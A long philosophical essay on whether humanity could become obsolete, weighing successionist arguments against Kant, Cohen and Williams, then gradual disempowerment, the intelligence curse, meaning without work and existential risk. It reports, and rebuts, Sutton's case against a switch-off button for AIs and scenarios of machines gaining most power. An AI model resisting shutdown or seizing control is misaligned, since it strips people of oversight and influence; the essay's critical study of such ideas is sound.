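Kant based dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles, which he thought any rational being would have, human or not. A successor might therefore have dignity too, but that doesn't support the case for replacing humans. If people and machines both had dignity, neither could substitute for the other, so it would be wrong to kill people to make room for machines or to delete the machines to make room for people.

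For a more capable successor to make humanity obsolete, it would have to matter more morally than people do. The essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes theories that would allow this. If moral standing depends on pleasure, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much greater weight. If it depends on rationality, a vastly more rational machine might have superhuman standing. Kant would have to reject both conclusions, because he held that dignity has no price. If dignity came in amounts, we could ask how many people were worth one machine, and the answer would be a price. The pleasure theory also has unwelcome results among people, since a hospital that followed it would treat cheerful patients before depressed ones.

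Kant's distinction gives a reason not to treat any person as replaceable, but it gives less reason to preserve the species. Suppose everyone freely decided not to have children, and machines took over the empty cities a century later. Nobody would have treated anyone as replaceable. There may still be something wrong with this ending, depending on the value of humanity's continued existence, but Kant's distinction doesn't explain what it is.

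### Cohen on keeping what we have

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism that may help answer this question. In "Rescuing Conservatism", he argues that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would replace a thing whenever something else had more. Cohen thought this misunderstands valuing, because when we value a painting, we value that particular painting and not just the beauty it adds to the world.

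He called this *particular value* and distinguished it from *personal value*, which a thing has for someone because of their connection to it. A man may want to keep a worn-out wallet because his wife gave it to him, though it would mean nothing to a stranger.

In 1506 Pope Julius II began to replace St Peter's in Rome, a basilica nearly 1,200 years old and in poor repair. The new church is one of the most admired buildings in the world, and some visitors may like it better than they would have liked the old one. But Cohen's view explains why they might still be sorry that the old one is gone, since even a greater building does not completely make up for its loss.

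We can put the disagreement in symbols. Let *E* be the value of what exists and *N* the value of what could replace it. Someone who only wants as much value as possible will replace the old thing whenever

*N* > *E*

while someone who agrees with Cohen will do so only if

*N* > *E* + *K*

where *K* is the weight of the reason to keep what we have. Cohen gave no figure for *K*, and he accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh it. He also had no wish to preserve injustice, so his view wouldn't protect the cruelty that Dietrich complains about.

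A successionist can accept all this and reply that *N* is enormous, so almost any *K* would be too small against a civilisation that filled the galaxy with happy minds. One reader of *Alignment and succession* argues similarly that once we say what makes things valuable, we may find that replacing people would be best by our own standard. They want us to think very carefully before doing anything irreversible, but think it illegitimate to rule out every form of successionism now.

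The rule that better things should replace good ones would also apply to humanity's successors. If AI designs better AI, as Sutton expects, each new kind would have to make way for the next, perhaps within months. Faggella might welcome this, since he wants life to go on changing. But anyone who hopes the successors will have long and happy lives needs a reason to keep them once something better is available. Cohen's reason would work, but it applies to people before it applies to any successor.

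### Williams and the human side

Other people defend humanity because it is theirs. *Why I am not a successionist* favours having our actual descendants settle the planets slowly over having an AI settle them quickly, even if the AI produced more good overall. It compares two histories. In one, chimpanzee-like apes evolve into people. In the other, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The chimpanzees have no reason to think of the llamas as their future, though the llamas may be admirable.

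The best-known philosophical defence of this attitude is Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. Williams thought that *speciesism*, or favouring one's own species, works differently from racism, though its critics often compare the two. Racists usually feel they need some further claim, such as that the people they despise are stupid or dishonest. But when we rescue someone from a fire, "she's a human being" is reason enough, regardless of her intelligence.

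He also denied that this requires people to matter to the universe. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. People are important to people, and Williams thought they needn't apologise for that. This conflicts with Sutton's request to set the human point of view aside. Someone who says that the universe would be better off with machines in charge is giving their own opinion.

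Williams then imagines fair-minded, well-informed aliens, wiser than people, who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks we should ask anyone ready to go along with them, "Which side are you on?" The aliens' aim would give people reason to resist, however good the arguments for it were.

An obvious objection is that people in ethnic wars hear the same question, and loyalty to their group doesn't justify killing their neighbours. Persuasion's *Yes, human beings are exceptional* responds to the comparison with racism by arguing that racism is evil because it wrongly claims that groups differ in moral worth, whereas human beings may really have special qualities. This defence is risky against a successor, because a machine might have more of those qualities. Williams's defence doesn't depend on such a comparison.

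But partiality has limits. A mother may feed her own son before the neighbour's, but she may not steal the neighbour's food or lock his child in a cellar. Similarly, people may refuse to hand their world over to machines, and they may decide not to build machines that would want it, since a mind that never exists can't be deprived. But if conscious machines did exist, the fact that they aren't human wouldn't justify mistreating them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He is right if those systems can suffer or have aims of their own, and Williams's argument doesn't show otherwise.

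### Room for more than one kind of mind

None of this requires people to make way. In a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who did the wrong thing. Few parents would, but parents do stop their children from hurting people, and they don't agree to let their children kill them. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton began his answer by saying that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But wiping out the Belgians would be wrong because of what it would do to them, whether or not their DNA is sacred, and the same is true of wiping out humanity.

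It also isn't clear what role the successor would take over. Faggella wants it to determine the future path of life. But he titled his interview with Sutton *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, and the first step in Sutton's argument is that nobody runs the world. If humanity never had the job of directing the future, it can't become obsolete in that job. A successor that did direct the future would be taking a new kind of power, and being good at using that power wouldn't be enough to justify taking it.

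Sutton's own political views suggest that people and machines could cooperate without either being the other's successor. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he says that both AI and human flourishing can come from "decentralized cooperation", in which different agents pursue different goals.

A successionist would give up very little by sharing the galaxy. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so machines that settled all of them except the Sun would lose at most about one part in 100 billion of the galaxy. The enormous value of *N* is therefore mostly a reason to create new minds, with little bearing on whether to remove existing ones. Removing people would be justified only if the machines' use of one more star were worth more than everyone who lives near it. That is possible on some theories about pleasure, but it is much harder to defend than the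 claim that a whole galaxy of new minds would be worth more than humanity.

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this "a very important point". In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a May 2026 Vox article, the former congressman Brad Carson tells one of Faggella's symposiums that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replies that Carson is in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. If Faggella is right, succession is hard to justify by Sutton's test, because most people outside that room haven't agreed to a successor.

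A voluntary arrangement might not last, though. If Sutton's fourth step is right, the machines would end up with most of the power, and people would keep their one star only as long as the machines let them.

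## What do people lose if they are no longer needed?

People who are no longer needed could lose their influence or their sense of purpose, and a remedy for one loss may do nothing for the other. If people kept their one star only because the machines allowed it, they would have lost most of their influence, even if they lived well there. A retired judge, by contrast, may still vote, own shares and sit on the parish council, yet feel that her life lacks purpose.

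### Influence that comes from being needed

If the bakers walk out, a bakery has nothing to sell, so its owner has a reason to listen to them whether or not he likes them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Whoever is in charge therefore has to keep other people fed, trained and reasonably content. If AI does the work and the thinking, those in charge no longer have to do this. People also become less able to steer these systems, because a strike by workers nobody needs achieves nothing. All of this could happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

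In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people, who can buy them because they earn wages. If AI takes over the work, firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, and *absolute disempowerment* when people can't meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

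People may stop training for a job before AI can do it. A student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies may decide not to become a radiologist, and a hospital that expects the same may decide not to train radiologists. With fewer radiologists, the hospital will then need the AI sooner than it otherwise would.

Customs and beliefs have also needed people to carry them, which limits how much they can harm those people and still survive. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have a handful. AI systems that write and spread ideas could keep a harmful belief going with few human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their articles became training data,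 and a later model from another company would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that ideas can already survive without people.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was resisting them. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI police and soldiers wouldn't refuse, and that AI surveillance would let a government prevent protests. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, and even what existing laws meant.

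Taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income could replace lost wages, but the paper argues that citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. They would have to trust the state more just as they lost their influence over it. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to lobby for more automation, as tobacco companies spent decades using theirs to influence governments and public opinion.

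But the tobacco companies eventually lost much of that fight. Governments restricted advertising and smoking in public places, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent. So economic power doesn't always capture the state. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the campaigners won in a society that still needed its citizens, and that it took them half a century.

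### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful through elections or revolt. Suppose a year of school costs a government $10,000 per pupil and later brings in $15,000 of extra tax. A government that cared only about revenue would build schools. If AI did most of the work and the extra tax fell to $2,000, the same government would close them. Drago and Laine use schools to answer the objection that people will always want human teachers, arguing that even if parents want them, somebody has to fund the schools.

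They call this loss of incentive the *intelligence curse*, after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. A ruler who gets his money from oil can neglect everyone except the people who run and guard the wells.

Rulers with large resource incomes do not all treat their people alike. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

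Eibl and Hertog think that rulers of oil states build hospitals and schools when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south of the country. If Eibl and Hertog are right, he built hospitals because he feared Omanis might revolt, not because he needed their work. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives way to threats can take back what he gave, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes people's influence depend on force rather than labour. People whose work had no value might keep their influence as long as they could still threaten a government.

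The Democratic Republic of Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, fits the theory less well. They point to more than $24 trillion of minerals in a country where nearly three quarters of the people live on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals are untapped, so they don't fund the government. The country has also been through terrible wars. By their figures, the Congolese state gets about a third of its revenue from mining and the Norwegian state gets about 30 per cent from oil, so the share of revenue from natural resources can't explain why Norwegians are so much better off.

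Norway had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest civil service before it found oil. It has saved much of its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that good institutions can protect people if a country has them before the money arrives. But it doesn't show that institutions can protect people when the state no longer needs anyone, because about 70 per cent of Norway's revenue comes from other sources, including the taxes of people with jobs.

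Political scientists also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they earned more from resources. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it never built other industries, so comparing it with a well-governed one can wrongly suggest that oil caused the bad government. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. On that view, oil income is dangerous because it goes straight to rulers. Income from AI might be less dangerous if it went to millions of shareholders, or more dangerous if a government owned the only good AI.

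Being needed doesn't guarantee influence either. Nearly nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work outside government. Qatar couldn't function without them, but they can't vote, and the government can deport them. Qatari citizens, whose work the country needs much less, get well-paid public jobs and free health care. A foreign builder has little influence because he can't easily withhold his work, and another builder would replace him if he did.

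### Children and pensioners

Many people already live well without anyone needing their work. In 1900 nearly a fifth of American children aged ten to fifteen had jobs. By the 1930s most child workers had left factories and mines for school, and parents had lost the wages their children used to earn. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes how children became economically worthless but emotionally priceless over the same period, and adults protected them more as they became less useful.

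Governments had a selfish reason to go along with this, since an educated child would later pay more tax. That doesn't explain why many countries pay for the lifelong care of people too severely disabled ever to work, or why rich countries spend an average of about 8 per cent of their output on pensions. Kulveit and colleagues write that societies have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". This is too strong, because people also care about each other and make laws accordingly.

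But having a vote helps. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to grow old. Children can't vote, and no voter expects to be a child again. In 2021 the United States temporarily paid most parents a much larger child benefit, and child poverty, on a measure that counts such benefits, fell to 5.2 per cent. Congress let the benefit lapse, and child poverty rose to 12.4 per cent the next year, partly because other pandemic aid also ended. American pensions, by contrast, continue unless Congress votes to change them.

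Children and pensioners also live among working adults who love them, and governments still need those adults. If everyone depended on others for income, as pensioners do, that income would have to come from whoever owned the AI. No existing country shows what would happen then.

### Would obedient AI be enough?

Soon after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he doubted that people would lose power in this way if AI systems reliably did what their users intended, at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Kulveit answered that companies, states and other organisations, rather than individuals, will develop and deploy most AI, and that these organisations are less closely tied to human interests than they seem. Their AI could do what they intended while people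 in general lost power.

Greenblatt's answer works best for people who already have something to bargain with. A woman with shares in an AI company could have an honest AI manage them and warn her about a shareholder vote that might hurt her interests. If she had no savings or job, an equally honest AI could only tell her that her position was weak. Much depends on whether people secure shares or legal rights while others still need their work.

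AI may create so much wealth that nobody needs to bargain. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would be enough to give everyone today's average income, and even a slightly generous elite could afford that. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would reduce conflict, but reply that greed has no natural stopping point and that it is unwise to rely on any arrangement in which you have no power. The Irish famine of 1845 to 1852, in which about a million people died, supports their argument. The British government spent less than £10 million on relief, much of it as loans, and then about £70 million on the Crimean War. It could have afforded to save many more people, but the starving had little power to make it do so.

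### Shallow and deep redundancy

Suppose all this goes well, and everyone has a secure income and a vote that counts. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would have left to do. He calls human effort *shallowly redundant* if machines can do all paid work. A translator would no longer have a job, but she would still have to exercise to stay fit and bring up her children well if she wanted them to grow up kind. Effort is *deeply redundant* if people don't need it for any practical end. The translator could then stay fit by taking a pill, and a machine could bring up her children better than she could.

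In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman reports Bostrom's view that loving parents might have to step aside for a robot that never lost its temper. Lederman isn't sure, because much of what parents do meets small needs, and the good of people helping each other may outweigh their helping less well than a robot would. Parents also won't be completely redundant as long as a girl in a school play looks for her father rather than the most attentive audience available.

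### Sparrow against obsolescence, Danaher for it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has made the most detailed case that obsolescence would be bad for people, in papers about human enhancement published in 2015 and 2019. Suppose that parents edit an embryo's genes in 2050 to make their daughter cleverer, and that by 2055 doctors can achieve twice the improvement. She will grow up behind children five years younger, and they will soon fall behind the next group. Sparrow thinks such people would have shorter careers, worry more about their status, and resent having been born too soon. Longer lives could make this worse, since someone who lived to 1,000 might be out of date for 950 years. The daughter couldn't simply enjoy her improved mind either, because she would know while solving a Sudoku that others could solve it faster.

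Danaher replies that machines are a more likely rival than enhanced people, and that losing to a machine should hurt less. He compares a factory that closes because nobody wants its product with one that dismisses half its workers for doing badly. Closure is terrible for everyone, but the workers share the loss, and none of them has a reason to feel like a failure. He also thinks much of the harm Sparrow describes comes from societies that value people for what they produce, so the remedy is to change those values.

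He also argues that people should welcome widespread obsolescence. If nobody needs you, employers and strangers no longer set your standards. Lambert saw a similar freedom in old age. Sparrow would rather have governments slow the technology down. Danaher doubts that they can be relied on to do this, because governments, like companies, can gain an advantage by automating first. He thinks it may be better to build a culture that accepts obsolescence.

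This freedom is worth much more to someone who has an income and some influence than to someone who has neither. Danaher's discussion of driving suggests another limit. If self-driving cars become much safer than people, he writes, society may come to regard human driving as it now regards drink-driving. Someone who loved driving would then lose more than a job, because other people would no longer let her drive. It is easiest to stay free to do something worse than machines do when it hurts nobody, as in chess.

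### Losses that other activities don't make good

Danaher expects people who lose their jobs to find meaning elsewhere, perhaps in better things than work. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that there are other sources of meaning but denies that they make up for the loss, at least during the transition to a society without work.

Part of his argument is that most rich countries treat a steady job as proof that a person contributes. When someone loses her job while her neighbours keep theirs, she may lose her standing, her routine and many of her friends, and she may come to think less of herself. Joining a choir won't fully make up for these losses.

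Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a *ground project*, an undertaking that gives someone a reason to go on living. Such projects take years to build, and a trucker who loses her job can't simply decide to care as much about pottery. Scripter calls this the *accessibility problem*. A good source of meaning may be out of reach for someone whose skills, habits and self-image developed around something else. He calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a *meaning whack*, and the loss of a whole kind of source, such as an occupation, a *meaning wipe*. If AI removed all trucking jobs within a few years, truckers would suffer both, even if a basic income paid their bills.

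Scripter is right that gaining one thing doesn't undo the loss of another. A widower who marries again may be as happy as before, but he has still lost his first wife. That doesn't mean we should prevent every such loss. A nurse who had devoted her life to polio patients might have lost her ground project when the vaccine came, but nobody would have withheld it for her sake. Scripter doesn't claim otherwise, though he has some sympathy with proposals to slow AI down. His argument depends on people having built their lives around work, so it can't show that children who grew up in a world without jobs would miss having them.

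Lederman reaches a similar view by examining his own dread. He grew up admiring discoverers and fears a world in which machines discover everything first. But he decides that being first isn't what matters. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life any worse, because he still saved so many people.

Helping people is harder to give up, because Lederman thinks meeting others' needs is good in itself, and a world without needed work would lose that good. He still denies that such a world would be worse overall, partly because so many jobs are bad, and partly because he thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease for leaving him with nobody to rescue. People could still have love, art and travel, and could take on difficult projects for their own sake, as they already do when they run marathons.

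Lederman compares what he feels to the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The villages had their own words for chestnuts boiled, dried or made into porridge, and a name for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. Younger people drive up the mountain and don't learn the names. Even the old people don't want to go back to life fifty years ago, when they couldn't be sure of a meal, but it is reasonable for them to grieve. Lederman grieves for his own way of life in the same spirit, and expects that his grandchildren won't need to.

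The comparison supports grief better than it supports his confidence about the future. Young people in the valley gave up the dialect for something else that other people needed from them, such as work in a city. One reader of the essay, Jason Polak, thought that most people couldn't find real meaning without goals beyond games. Lederman answered that academics may be worse than other people at living without work, because they love their jobs. Neither had evidence from a world where people's work isn't needed. Another reader pointed out that people might be too worried about food and shelter to think about meaning. Lederman agreed that this was the more important problem, and said he had been asking only about the best case.

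### The unemployed of Marienthal

Almost everyone in Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, lived off one textile factory, which closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment relief. Borrowing from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging, and clubs lost members. The researchers had expected people with so much free time might read more or become more active in politics. Men walked down the main street more slowly than women, and when the researchers asked them to record what they did each hour, they could account for very little of the day.

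The women had lost their factory jobs too, but they still had to cook, mend clothes and look after children on much less money, so their days kept a structure that the men's had lost. This suggests that having something necessary to do helps people even when it is unpaid.

Jahoda later argued that a job has latent functions, in Merton's sense, as well as its manifest function of providing an income. It divides up the day, brings workers into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that now includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants were better off in most of these respects, as well as financially.

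Marienthal also counts against Danaher's hope that people who become obsolete together will support each other. Everyone had lost the same factory, but villagers increasingly reported their neighbours to the authorities for working while claiming relief, and most of the later accusations were unfounded. Danaher says only that such people have better reasons for solidarity, however, and hunger makes those reasons harder to act on.

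Poverty makes the study hard to apply to a rich society without work. The families the researchers called "unbroken", who still made plans, had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult or the equivalent in children, while those they called apathetic had 19. The villagers also lived in a country that expected men to work. A 2014 study of German survey data by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb helps separate the effect of this expectation from the effect of having no job. It found that long-unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they had no more work than before. As retirees, they were no longer failing to do what others expected of them. If nobody worked, that source of misery might disappear for everyone, but people might still miss the shared purpose and the reason to get out of bed.

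### Chess and Go after the machines

People still play chess, although machines have been better at it since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The website Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, though many of those accounts must be inactive. Players use programs to find their mistakes, and spectators use them to see who is winning. Polak complained in his reply to Lederman that computers have still spoiled part of the game, because world championship matches now depend so heavily on preparation with them. He thinks this is why some players have taken up a version that shuffles the starting position.

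The Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost four games to one to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that there was now an entity nobody could defeat. Other professionals kept playing and improved. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, covering 5.8 million moves played over 71 years, found that after superhuman programs made people obsolete for finding the best move, players made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before.

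Lee's reaction resembles the Promethean shame that Anders described, but it also fits Scripter's argument. He had built his life around being the best at Go, and the game's continued popularity didn't restore that. An amateur who played on Sundays lost much less. The players who stayed are those who still found the game worth playing, so their contentment doesn't show how the players who quit feel.

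Chess is a favourable case in another way, because people play it mostly for its own sake. A surgeon may love operating, but if a machine did it more safely, patients would refuse to let her continue for her own satisfaction. She could practise on models, as people now play chess, but she would no longer be saving anyone, which may be why she loved operating.

The men of Marienthal had too little money and lived among people who still expected them to work. Chess players have enough to live on partly because they or others still do needed work, and most have someone who relies on them outside chess. With deep redundancy, people could be rich, free of any expectation that they should work, and unneeded even at home. They might also have grown up that way, so we can't infer much about how they would feel from the despair of the men in Marienthal or the enjoyment of chess players.

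## Is survival the right test of human relevance?

People whom nobody needed, at work or at home, would still be alive, but survival alone may not make them relevant. Survival can depend on others' choices, as it does for the giant panda, which is alive largely because people decided to protect it.

"Relevant" is vaguer than "obsolete". Someone who asks whether humanity will stay relevant could be asking any of five questions, which may have different answers: whether people will still exist, be useful to anyone, have influence over what happens, have interests that others ought to take into account, or live well.

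| Case | Exists | Useful to others | Has influence | Has interests that count | Lives well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horse today | Yes | For riding and racing, rarely for work | Very little | Yes | Some do |
| The dodo | No | No | No | No longer | No |
| The Swedish monarchy | Yes | For ceremonies | Very little | The king does, but the institution doesn't | The king does |
| Comfortable people with no say over their future | Yes | Perhaps not | No | Yes | Yes, for now |

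Sweden's king lost his part in choosing the government and his command of the armed forces under a constitution that took effect in 1975. The monarchy survived by giving up its power, and the king still opens parliament every year. The people in the last row, who might survive a mild form of gradual disempowerment, would be in a weaker position than the king because he is protected by the laws of a democracy, while they would depend entirely on whoever was in charge.

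A species does not have to be useful to people to survive, and its usefulness can even lead to its extinction. Head lice have lived on people throughout history without being useful to anyone, while Steller's sea cow died out because hunters found it so useful. Usefulness protects a species only if its users maintain its numbers, as farmers did with horses.

A being's interests don't stop mattering morally because something else outperforms it. A horse can suffer no matter how well a tractor ploughs. But having interests that matter gives little protection by itself. The patients whom the Nazi regime gassed had interests that mattered as much as anyone's, but they had no influence over the doctors who ignored them.

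### What survival has in its favour

People have to exist before they can be useful, influential or happy. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a population can recover from very large losses. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, but within roughly two centuries the population had recovered.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for millions of years. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many horribly, even if humanity doesn't go extinct.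 The key difference from extinction seems to be that other people will survive them.

Survivors can also change their minds about what is worth doing. The Vikings raided monasteries, but some of their descendants now award the Nobel Peace Prize. If humanity had ended in the year 900, nobody would have been left to improve on the Vikings' idea of a good life. Similarly, people who lose one purpose can look for another as long as they are alive.

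This last argument works only for survivors who have some influence. People who lived like pandas in a reserve might form new purposes but be unable to act on them. And even if survival is necessary for relevance, that doesn't make it a good test of relevance. A concert can't take place without air in the hall, but the presence of air doesn't show whether the concert is any good.

### People who come after us

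Future people also matter to the people alive now. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean other people's lives after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so the people now alive will be the last. The second scenario is a better test of whether future people matter to us, because infertility doesn't kill anyone. The asteroid would kill the reader's friends and children, and grief for them could explain the reader's distress.

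Scheffler conjectures that people in these worlds would stop valuing much of what they do. Blumenthal-Barby's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* includes research in science, technology and medicine among the activities that would suffer. That is easy to believe of a scientist working on a cancer treatment she expects to take sixty years to develop. James goes further and imagines people losing interest even in food and sex.

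Scheffler concludes that people are less egoistic than they think. In a passage from Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he acknowledges that many people are terrified of dying, but argues that the end of humanity would be a greater threat to their ability to care about other things. Most people continue with long-term projects, such as planting trees, even though they know they will die.

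This is a guess about psychology, and a novel is weak evidence for it. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that both scenarios might preserve value and meaning. A nurse in an infertile world would still have patients to comfort, and people could still play chess. The timing of the end also matters. Scheffler discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. The audience laughs, although the boy is right that nothing on Earth will last for ever.

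So perhaps people mostly need the next few generations. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening extinction, so our descendants may face a painful choice between the partial and impartial reasons.

Even if Scheffler is right, human survival isn't enough for his purposes. The cancer researcher needs people who can still use her work. If a machine found the cure next week, her project would be over even though everyone had survived. Other projects could outlast humanity. A physicist, for example, may not mind whether people or machines finish her theory. But some projects do require human survival, such as a man's hope that his great-grandchildren will sing the family's songs.

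### Humanity's final value

Scheffler's argument gives people who don't mind being the last generation little reason to continue humanity. Suppose again that everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody was unhappy about it. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes *equivalence views*, on which extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, from *further-loss views*, on which extinction is also bad for some other reason. On an equivalence view, extinction in this case needn't be bad at all.

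Johann Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for thinking that human extinction would be bad. One is that we should want as many happy lives as possible, other things being equal. But a couple with two children don't seem to have made the world worse by not having a third. Many people share this *intuition of neutrality*, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy". If extra people only make an outcome hard to compare with others, then a policy that harms people now might no longer count as worse if it also adds new people, because their addition would cancel out the harm.

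The other reason is that humanity has final value, and the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. A person who loves the Welsh language wants it to have speakers in the next century, but she needn't want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, Frick can hold that there should be a next generation without holding that it should be large. Mogensen groups him with Cohen, whose conservatism about existing things gave people a reason to regret the loss of the old St Peter's.

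It is less clear what preserving humanity requires. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper, notes that Frick leaves this open, and suggests that most people don't use the word to mean simply all living humans. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), some of our descendants have become the Eloi, who are small, gentle and incurious and spend their days playing and eating fruit. Others, the Morlocks, clothe and eat them. The Eloi have survived, live comfortably until they are killed, and are useful to the Morlocks. But if humanity has final value because of what people can understand and do, most of that value has gone.

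### Survival without potential

The Eloi's fate would count as a catastrophe under Nick Bostrom's definition of an *existential risk*. *Existential Risk* (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave a life sentence in prison and severe brain damage as comparable outcomes for one person, because the person survives but can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to.

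The definition covers intelligent life from Earth, whether or not it is human. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) therefore calls human extinction neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Human extinction might not count as a catastrophe if the machines that replaced people built a splendid civilisation. A worthless machine civilisation would count as one, even if the machines conserved some people as we have conserved pandas.

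"Potential" is also hard to pin down. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined by lost potential or by lost expected value. A country whose dictator has an effective secret police keeps its potential because it could still become free one day, but its expected value is low because that is unlikely.

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests the rule with a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero. The government would also be authoritarian, which would make all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Following maxipok would mean choosing this government, even though a 99 per cent chance of the full value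 is better than a guaranteed 95 per cent of it.

### MacAskill's arithmetic

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the future may matter about as much as making sure that there is one. Let *S* be the probability of surviving this century, and *F* the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the best that people could feasibly achieve. Then

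*expected value of the future = S × F*

MacAskill's example sets *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, which he says is close to his own view.

| | *S* | *F* | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Certain survival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Full value if we survive | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Achieving full value would gain 36 times as much as making survival certain. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.10 both equal 0.10.

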